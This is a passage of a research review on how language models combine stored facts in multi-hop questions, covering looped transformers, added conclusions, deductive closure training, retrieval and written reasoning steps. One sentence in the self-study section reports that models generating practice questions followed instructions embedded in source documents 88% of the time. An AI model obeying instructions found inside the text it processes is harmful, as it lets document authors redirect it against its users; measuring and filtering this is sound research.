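The model had still found the bridge. After the first loop, it gave the right entity a probability of almost 1 for both graphs. But its internal state did not look much like that entity's embedding, with a cosine similarity of 0.33 in the first graph and 0.27 in the second, and embeddings are what the bottom layer normally receives. Fu and colleagues therefore mixed some of the embedding into the state between the loops:

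new state = (1 − *α*) × old state + *α* × embedding of the predicted bridge.

Without further training, setting *α* to 0.1 raised accuracy on the second graph from 8.3% to 25.9%, and a value of about 0.5 brought both graphs close to 100%. The model had stored the facts and could do both lookups, but the first lookup passed the bridge to the second in the wrong form.

Shi found that making the bridge resemble its input embedding helped little in Qwen and Llama. The two results are compatible because a loop returns the bridge to the bottom layer, which works with embeddings. In an ordinary transformer, later layers use the bridge, and these layers are suited to input that many layers have already processed.

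DiscoLoop, the model the paper is named after, does the mixing by itself. Between loops, it predicts tokens from the state at each position, averages their embeddings weighted by probability, and adds the result to the state. It reached near-perfect accuracy on both graphs, and about 95% on the second when the facts were English sentences such as "Finley's teacher is Anya". It also had substantial success on three-hop questions about the second graph, while a plain loop failed completely on them.

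Fu and colleagues also trained models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for the plain loop. This is weak evidence that the design improves deduction in ordinary language models, because there was only one model per method and none of the benchmarks was a two-hop test.

In November 2026, Zhang and Chen (a different Zhang) repeated the two-graph test in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, with every fact written as a short sentence. The plain loop, DiscoLoop and an ordinary eight-layer model all scored below 32% on the first graph and at or below 1.2% on the second. Doubling the number of training conclusions didn't fix this.

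So a plain loop works in some experiments and fails in others:

| Study | Conclusions per practised fact | Unpractised facts | Plain loop on unpractised facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 12.6 | 5% of one graph | Succeeds slowly |
| Kohli and colleagues | 7.2 | 5% of one graph | Succeeds |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7.2 | 5% of one graph | 54–84% |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 | A separate graph | 8% |
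| Zhang and Chen | 2 or 4 | A separate graph | Fails |

Zhang and Chen suggest that a plain loop needs more conclusions per fact than they provided. That is plausible, but the studies with few conclusions per fact are also the ones with a separate graph, so we can't tell which of the two is the cause by comparing studies. Finding out would require testing a separate graph with seven or more conclusions per fact, or a single graph with two.

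### Three conditions for combining unpractised facts

Zhang and Chen propose that a model can combine unpractised facts when its design meets three conditions:

1. Both lookups use the computation that answers single-fact questions.
2. The bridge enters the second lookup as its token embedding.
3. The position that gives the answer can't read the answer it predicted in the first loop.

An ordinary transformer fails to meet the first condition because its upper layers need their own copy of each fact. A plain loop fails to meet the second. DiscoLoop fails to meet the third because it feeds each position's prediction back to that same position. When it processes a single fact, such as Bo's doctor being Di, the first loop already produces "Di", so the second can copy it. The second loop is trained on the second graph only through single facts, so if it can copy the answers, it doesn't need to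 learn to look them up. When Zhang and Chen removed the feedback at the answer position, DiscoLoop scored 97% and 100% on the second graph in two runs with Fu and colleagues' symbols.

They then built a family of looped models called Baton to meet the conditions. Baton stores the first loop's predictions as embeddings in separate slots, one beside each word. The answer position can read the slots of earlier words but not its own. When training rewarded only the final answer, two of the three versions scored 98% to 100% on the second graph.

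To test the second condition, Zhang and Chen filled the slots with raw internal states instead of embeddings. Accuracy stayed at 92% to 94% on the first graph but fell to 3% or less on the second, although the model still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions. They had predicted this failure before running the test, so it supports their account better than the failures they used to devise it.

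### Learning to predict every word

Wang, Kohli and Fu all trained their models to predict only the last token, the answer. A language model learns to predict every token, including many it can't know in advance. For example, the word after "Ann's teacher's" could be "boss", "cook" or "doctor".

When Zhang and Chen trained Baton to predict every token, the best version learned to combine facts from the second graph and then partly lost the ability. Its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and ended at 49%, with final scores from 14% to 86% across six runs. Another version never learned to combine these facts. It relied on one position to produce the bridge, Bo, but training now pushed that position to predict the next word, such as "boss". When the researchers dropped that target, accuracy peaked at 93% on average before falling to 6%.

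Late in training, the best version still recalled every fact in the second graph and nearly always identified the bridge, but the second lookup no longer worked. Accuracy fell partly because each training sentence shows only one of several possible next words. Replacing that word with the frequencies of all the words that follow at that point in the training set raised the final average to 73%, but accuracy still declined. Treating every possible relation as equally likely helped less, with a final average of 58%. Zhang and Chen traced the remaining decline to the words before the answer in two-hop sentences, but did not find out how those words cause it.

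These results raise the possibility that ordinary language-model training hinders silent deduction. However, the small models trained on the same 20,000 sentences 3,000 times, while a language model trains on most of its text only a few times and may never reach the stage at which the ability fades. The decline also has causes other than training to predict every word. With rotary position encoding, the kind Llama uses, the same version of Baton declined from 99% to 82% on average even when training rewarded only the answer.

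### How much practice longer chains need

Longer chains of facts can require far more training examples, even when every fact is practised. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on facts about invented people and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Their larger invented world had 500 people and 20 kinds of relation. For each chain length, the table compares the smallest training set that succeeded with the next smaller one they tried.

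| Hops | Training questions | Accuracy | Next smaller set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 20,000 | 99.9% | Not tested | – |
| Three | 200,000 | 94.6% | 100,000 | 4.9% |
| Four | 2,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 6.3% |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of questions needed by ten, or by four or five in a smaller world with 250 people and 10 relations. Three hop counts are too few to establish that the growth is exponential, but it is clearly fast.

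The cause is the number of possible sequences of relations, which grows from 20² = 400 for two hops to 20⁴ = 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps of a four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were again enough. The model still had to combine four facts, so the length of the chain wasn't the main problem. The model also didn't have to see every sequence with every person, since the 2 million four-hop questions were only an eighth of those possible.

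Teaching the model short chains before long ones reduced the data it needed, though longer chains still needed more. Looped models may benefit more from this order. Kohli and colleagues trained theirs on 15,000 conclusions for every chain length, adding a new length only when the model had mastered the previous one. Their graph had 200 entities and 10 relations. One model, trained with a varying number of loops, took more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19 hops. The hard part seems to have been learning to repeat the same step.

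Running extra loops at test time also let the models handle longer chains than they had trained on. A model that had learned chains of up to 16 hops with eight loops could handle up to 24 hops with more loops. Past a certain number, further loops made it less confident in the right answer, a problem that Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. All these chains used facts the model had practised combining, so the results don't show whether it can handle long chains of facts it has only seen alone.

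Yao and colleagues also argue mathematically that the number of layers a model needs grows in proportion to the number of hops. In their four-hop model, each bridge entity appeared in a deeper layer than the one before. Running the same layers repeatedly in a loop provides that depth without adding weights.

### What ordinary pretraining teaches

All these small models were trained on thousands of practice questions. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, which appeared in November 2026, tests whether ordinary pretraining teaches the same skill without such questions. Its models have 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and most were trained on a trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text.

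The test puts all the facts in the prompt. It lists the birth years of three people, then pairs each of them with a new person who shares that year:

- Ann was born in 1987.
- Bob was born in the same year as Ann.
- Bob was born in the year of …

With two more people of each kind, there are three years to choose from, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%. Every other model scored within five percentage points of chance, including designs that replace attention with a fixed-size memory. Adding three solved examples to the prompt made no noticeable difference. When the prompt stated the person's birth year directly, every model scored at least 99%.

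Each score comes from 1,000 questions and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so 50% is well above the one-third expected from guessing. The model could be solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest, since ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½. It could also be ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two, which would hardly count as deduction.

Lack of practice explains this failure better than a missing copy of a fact in the upper layers, which can't be the cause when the facts are in the prompt and every layer can attend to them. The small GPT-2 learned to answer two-hop questions about its invented people almost perfectly from 20,000 examples, while models many times its size learned very little from a trillion tokens of general text. The paper recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, because a skill missing at the end of pretraining can be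 hard to teach afterwards.

It also warns that larger models may well learn the skill, and stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.5 already have. An experiment that stops at 8 billion parameters can easily miss an ability that only begins to appear at that size.

The results from invented graphs may not carry over to the largest models for other reasons too. In those graphs, a fact is either practised or not, and it appears in only one wording. A leading model's training text states popular facts in thousands of ways and combines many of them with other facts, so most of the facts that testers ask about are probably practised to some degree. A model with far more layers and weights may also be able to store several copies of a fact. Wang and colleagues saw no change in the basic pattern when they enlarged their transformers, but even their larger models were much smaller than leading models.

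This difference between facts could carry over even to very large models, which would then do worse when the second fact is one that their training text states but rarely uses to draw a conclusion. Researchers could check this in models such as OLMo, whose training text is public, by counting how often each fact appears in combination with another.

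## Making implied conclusions available: added training text, retrieval and written steps

Looped models change the network, and a loss term that rewrites the bridge changes how the network learns. Developers can instead change only the text that a model reads or writes. They can work out conclusions in advance and add them to the training text, put the original documents in the prompt with the question, or let the model write out the facts before it answers.

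Models combine facts far better when the facts are in the prompt than when they are only in the weights, so all three methods move the inference into a prompt.

### Working out the conclusions before training

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the documents about gruds and abmes and write down what followed from them. They then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on both the documents and the new text. They call this method augmentation, and they used a local and a global version.

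Local augmentation gives the model one sentence at a time. The prompt includes worked examples, such as deriving "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". Given "gruds are a type of abmes", the model can write "abmes include gruds". It can't write "gruds are rony", because that conclusion needs a second premise from a different sentence.

In global augmentation, the model receives the whole training set followed by one document, and a prompt to list every consequence of that document. The model can now match "abmes" across two documents and write "gruds are rony".

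| Test | Plain fine-tuning | With added conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed facts about fictional celebrities | Near zero | Nearly perfect, like the model with the documents in its prompt |
| Reversed comparisons of invented creatures | Worse than with the documents in the prompt | Better than with the documents in the prompt |
| Syllogisms with "all", "some" and "no" | Somewhat above chance | Better than with the documents in the prompt |
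| Reversals and syllogisms about invented categories | Worse than with the documents in the prompt | Often better than with the documents in the prompt |
| Category holdouts | Poor | Still poor |

Global augmentation generally did best on the invented categories, though the differences between versions were small.

These gains don't show that the model became better at deduction. If the added text contains "gruds are rony", the fine-tuned model only has to recall that sentence. The model that wrote the text had already made the deduction from documents in its prompt. Category holdouts may have stayed hard because Gemini did poorly on them even with the documents in its prompt, and a model that can't draw a conclusion from the documents can't add it to the training text.

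The layout of the added text also affects how much the model learns. When a document states a fact and then rephrases it, the model can predict the rephrasing from the previous sentence, and learns little from doing so. Lampinen and colleagues got better results by making each sentence a separate training example. Without the added text, splitting documents this way sometimes lowered scores.

Most of the added computation comes before training. Global augmentation of 2,200 documents puts all 2,200 in the prompt 2,200 times, for a total of 4.84 million document reads. A system can avoid most of this work by processing the shared documents once and reusing the result, but the whole collection still has to fit in a prompt. After training, answering a question takes no extra computation.

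### Deductive closure training

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) trained models on conclusions the models had written. Given a seed statement, the model generates statements that the seed implies and others that contradict it, selects which of them to treat as true, and is then trained on those.

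To decide, the model estimates how likely each statement *r* is to be true or false on its own. The procedure then picks the set of verdicts *t* with the highest score:

score = *c* × P(*t*₁ | *r*₁) × P(*t*₂ | *r*₂) × …,

where *c* is 1 if the verdicts are consistent with one another and 0 if they aren't. Suppose a model gives "whales are fish" a 60% chance of being true, its implication "whales have gills" 10%, and the contradicting statement "whales are mammals" 95%. If the seed is true, whales must have gills and can't be mammals, so the score is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.003. If it is false, the best score is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.342. The model therefore rejects a statement that it would have accepted by itself.

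On a test of judging claims true or false, the method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 72% to 84% with no outside information. Without the consistency step, accuracy was 78%.

When a trusted source supplies the seed, the procedure treats it as true and discards whatever conflicts with it. Akyürek and colleagues used this version to teach the model false facts from MQuAKE, then asked questions that combined them with other facts. They prompted the model either for implications directly or for related facts first. The worked example for the second prompt starts from the statement that Stephen Hawking was born and raised in Russia, adds that the capital of Russia is Moscow, and concludes with the statement that the capital of Hawking's home country is Moscow. The table also includes MeLLo, a system that keeps the new facts outside the model and looks them up when needed.

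| Method | Accuracy after 10 new facts | Accuracy after 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new facts | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| MeLLo | 15.3% | 11.4% |
| Adding implications | 20.0% | 8.1% |
| Adding implications drawn with related facts | 41.7% | 12.3% |
| Adding both kinds | 30.0% | 15.4% |

Recalling the second fact before writing the conclusion helped a great deal when there were ten new facts. With a thousand, even the best method got about five out of six questions wrong.

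Many of the added statements were guesses rather than deductions, and training on them teaches the model to treat them as facts. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 30% to 36% of the implications written for MQuAKE strictly followed from the new fact, though 69% to 78% were plausible. For example, when told that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the model wrote that Billups was born in Finland.

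Having the model check its own statements helps only a little. In a sample from the true-or-false test, 74 of 100 statements were valid. A second check by the same model kept 33, of which 27 were valid. This raised the valid share from 74% to 82%, but it discarded 47 valid statements along with 20 invalid ones.

### Guessing which conclusions will matter

A large body of text implies too many conclusions to write down. The invented graph in the grokking experiments has 40,000 facts, and each leads to an entity with 20 facts of its own, which makes 800,000 two-hop conclusions and 16 million three-hop ones. Whoever writes the added text has to choose which conclusions to include, and the text doesn't directly help the model with the rest.

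Reversals show how much the choice of prompt matters. Lampinen and colleagues' local prompt contains examples of reversed sentences, and their model reversed the celebrity facts almost perfectly. Akyürek and colleagues asked more generally for the implications of statements about celebrities' parents. Their model wrote the reverse of only 22% of these statements, and its accuracy on reversed questions rose from 2% to 48%. The two studies also used different models and facts, but Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt written for this test could simply have produced all the answers.

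A model left to choose which parts of a document to ask about covers it unevenly. Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Study Reconsidered*, traced which parts of a document two Qwen3 models used when they wrote practice questions about it. Many passages received either no questions or a large number. Adding the heading "most important passage in this excerpt" above an unremarkable paragraph raised its share of the questions from 25% to 36%. Depending on the model and the documents, between 0.6% and 13.3% of the generated items had no reliable support in the text. The models also followed instructions that happened to appear in a document in 88% of cases, which filtering out such passages reduced to 13%. These figures don't measure the accuracy of a model trained on the generated text. Still, uneven coverage is a particular risk for a category like plims, which only one sentence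 mentions.

A developer can also train the model to write more useful text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write several sets of implications for each passage. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each set, tested the copies on questions about the passage, and trained the model to write more like the set that helped most. The model had to answer without seeing the passage, and its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, slightly higher than with text from the larger GPT-4.1. But the questions came from SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases in the passage, so the gain is mostly in recalling stated facts. The method also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate set needs its own round of fine-tuning.

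Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, kept this kind of added text and had the model choose which of its layers to update. Their reward subtracts a penalty for forgetting earlier passages:

reward = accuracy on the new passage − *λ* × average accuracy lost on earlier passages,

where *λ* sets how much forgetting counts. This improved both learning and retention compared with updating on one passage after another in the usual way. It cost 1,000 trial updates in training, from two rounds of 50 passages with ten candidates each.

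A good score on practice questions can also hide a weakness. In a common method, a model answers practice questions with some new rules in its prompt, and developers then fine-tune it on the correct answers with the rules removed. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) warns that if the model also sees a worked solution while writing these answers, they become easier to produce and check but may not teach it to use the rules by itself, especially when it has to combine them. Shi's comparison on MQuAKE is consistent with this warning, since fine-tuning with added practice questions scored about the same as plain fine-tuning when the new fact supplied the bridge.

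Added conclusions can also go out of date. If a developer later corrects "gruds are abmes", the model may still recall "gruds are rony" from added text that was derived from the old fact.

### Bringing the original text back

Retrieval doesn't require guessing the questions in advance, because the search for relevant text starts only when a question arrives. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues explain why this should help with conclusions that a text implies but doesn't state. The title comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty, and later went straight to the food or water when they needed it.

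The training sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" states the answer to "Who did Plato teach?" but only implies the answer to "Who taught Aristotle?" As in the reversal curse, a trained model can usually answer the first question from its weights, but to answer the second it needs the sentence in its prompt, which retrieval provides.

To test the idea, the researchers trained small transformers on 4,096 codebooks, each pairing 40 input symbols with output symbols. Some documents defined a codebook, and others used one to encode a message. For certain codebooks, a few pairs appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. The models could recite those pairs, and could use them to encode messages when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition there, their accuracy on those pairs was close to zero.

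A reversal test gave the same result. The model was trained on 20,000 facts in one direction and the reverse of 19,800 of them, but it still almost always failed to reverse the other 200.

The researchers then simulated a perfect search system, called an oracle. They knew which document held the needed fact, so they put it in the prompt with a few irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. With these documents, the model did very well on the held-out codes and reversals. Irrelevant documents alone gave no substantial improvement, so the improvement didn't come from simply adding text to the prompt.

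Retrieval worked this well only if the model had also learned to use the information in its prompt. One eighth of the reversal documents contained both a fact and its reverse. The model can predict the later sentence there by looking back at the earlier one, and it can use a retrieved document the same way. When the researchers removed these documents, accuracy on the held-out reversals was only about 12%, even with the oracle. In the codebook test, removing documents that contained both a definition and a message left accuracy at about 6%.

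The oracle also helped less with the invented categories, which the researchers attribute to the lack of such examples in those documents. That lack may matter less for a large pretrained model, whose training data includes many texts where one sentence follows from another. Even GPT-3 could reverse a statement in its prompt.

### What a real search has to find

Lampinen and colleagues used an oracle instead of a working search system, deliberately leaving the search problem aside. Two-hop questions make search harder. A search for "Where was Russ's spouse born?" can find "Russ is married to Hay" by matching the name Russ. But "Hay was born in Showing" contains no name from the question, so the system has to read the first document, pick out Hay and search again. If each search succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the other, both succeed 81% of the time.

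The question "Are gruds rony?" is easier in one respect, because it includes the first and last terms of the chain. A search for "gruds" and "rony" could find both premises at once, though it might also return every other document about rony creatures. For "What are gruds like?", the system again has to find the category before it can search for that category's properties.

MeLLo's scores on MQuAKE show that a real system can fall far short of an oracle. With Llama 2 7B, it got at least four in five questions wrong at every number of new facts tested. A stronger model would probably split the questions into parts and use the search results better, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

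Some errors remain even when the right documents are in the prompt. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B the two documents needed for each question, sometimes in different languages. In up to 18% of the questions it got wrong, it had answered both single-step questions correctly. Supplying those single-step questions as a guide helped much more than asking the model to think step by step. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, read the written reasoning of six models that were also given documents. They found missing and incorrect steps, but the most persistent fault was extra steps, in which a model drew on documents it didn't need. Both studies found faults in how models handle supplied text, so they don't show how often a model forgets a stored fact or recalls it wrongly.

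### What people do while they learn

People also have to answer questions they didn't expect while learning, and some prepare without being told to. In Han and McClelland's experiment with the chess ranking, people did better on the test than the fine-tuned models. Better memory can't explain the difference, because the models remembered every trained statement and the people didn't. People did learn the trained statements faster, passing 90% accuracy after about ten repetitions, while the models took 35.

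Afterwards, 29 of the 54 participants said they had largely kept the whole ranking in mind while learning, and 37 said they had done so during the test. The others had mostly remembered separate statements and recalled the ones they needed. Those who used a ranking scored about ten points higher on average. They also took roughly the same time on every kind of question, while the others slowed down on most of the new ones.

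Han and McClelland then gave Llama 3.1 70B the full ranking as a single line in its prompt. It answered almost perfectly, and its written reasoning was about equally long for every question. Given only the individual statements needed for each question, it did about as well as people, but it wrote more when it had to connect more statements. With all the training statements in the prompt, it did worse than people, even when it could reason in writing. So the model could do the task, but it needed someone to select or reorganize the facts first.

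A ranking takes less text than a list of added conclusions. One line with five names gives all ten comparisons between them, including those nobody thought to ask about. A category tree could do the same for gruds and plims. The evidence about people's strategies is only correlational, though. Finding the task easy may have made participants more likely to form a ranking, rather than the ranking helping them do well.

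### Writing out the remembered facts

Written steps need no added training text and no search. Once the model has written the bridge, only a one-hop question remains, so the chance of a right answer is roughly

P(right) = P(bridge recalled correctly) × P(second fact recalled correctly, given the written bridge).

In the test with Scala, Llama 3 8B got 20% right when it answered directly. Its recall of the new and real facts predicts a score of about 64% with written steps.

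By the same rule, the main weakness of written steps is that recall errors accumulate. If a model recalls each fact correctly 95% of the time, it gets all six facts in a six-hop chain right only 0.95⁶, or 74%, of the time. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had near-perfect recall of single facts, which predicts at least 98.8% accuracy on chains of up to four hops. It scored slightly lower, 96.8%, with written reasoning. Wrong recall should therefore explain only part of its few errors, assuming the facts in the chains were no harder to recall than those tested singly.

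In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model answers correctly after writing down a false fact. They took 100 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash to each question and used web searches to check every fact in the model's reasoning. On one set of questions, the final answer was right in 41.4% of the responses whose facts were all correct and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On another, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

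Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared responses to the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would suggest no effect. These slopes are weaker evidence than they appear, because some rates come from as few as ten responses, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a slope even when there is no real effect.

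Most of these questions also needed only one fact, and a false statement in the reasoning was often a side remark. False statements could well do more harm in real chains, because a false bridge in a two-hop chain leads the model to the wrong second fact.

Choosing only responses whose stated facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on one set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other. But checking those facts relied on web searches, and a system that can search the web could also look up the answer.

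Writing out text before answering can improve a model's accuracy even when the question doesn't require combining facts. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy was 26.2% on one question set and 55.4% on the other, compared with 20.6% and 45.7% without reasoning. Writing out related facts raised accuracy further. Better scores with written steps therefore don't prove that a model has deduced anything.

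*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether writing out steps helps a model recall a stored answer or work it out from other facts. If writing only aids recall, it should improve only stored answers, whereas working answers out should also improve those the model never stored. The paper concludes that the main benefit is better recall. This is another reason for tests of deduction to use conclusions that were absent from the training text.

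A model may also fail to write the step it needs. "Are gruds rony?" doesn't mention abmes, so a model may start with "gruds are drimp", which is true but doesn't help answer the question. Reasoning models don't necessarily recall facts well by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them on trivia questions and found that they did better when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Training them with rewards for correct answers also improved their recall. Strict reversals remain difficult even with written steps.

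Written steps also take extra time on every question, while added training text adds no time after training. The table matches remedies to failures. Some matches are based on how the remedies work rather than on a direct comparison.

| Failure | Remedy to try first | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls both facts but can't combine them silently | Written steps | It writes a false bridge or omits a step |
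| It has to answer at once, and developers can predict the questions | Added training text | The text contains errors or leaves out the needed conclusion |
| It learned an isolated fact in one direction only | Added text that states the reverse, or retrieval | Nobody foresaw the question, or the search misses the document |
| Only one document mentions the category | Retrieval | The search misses that document, or the model doesn't use it |
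| It doesn't reliably recall one of the facts | Retrieval | The second search fails because the first found the wrong bridge |
| The facts change often | Retrieval | Old facts in the weights compete with the new document |
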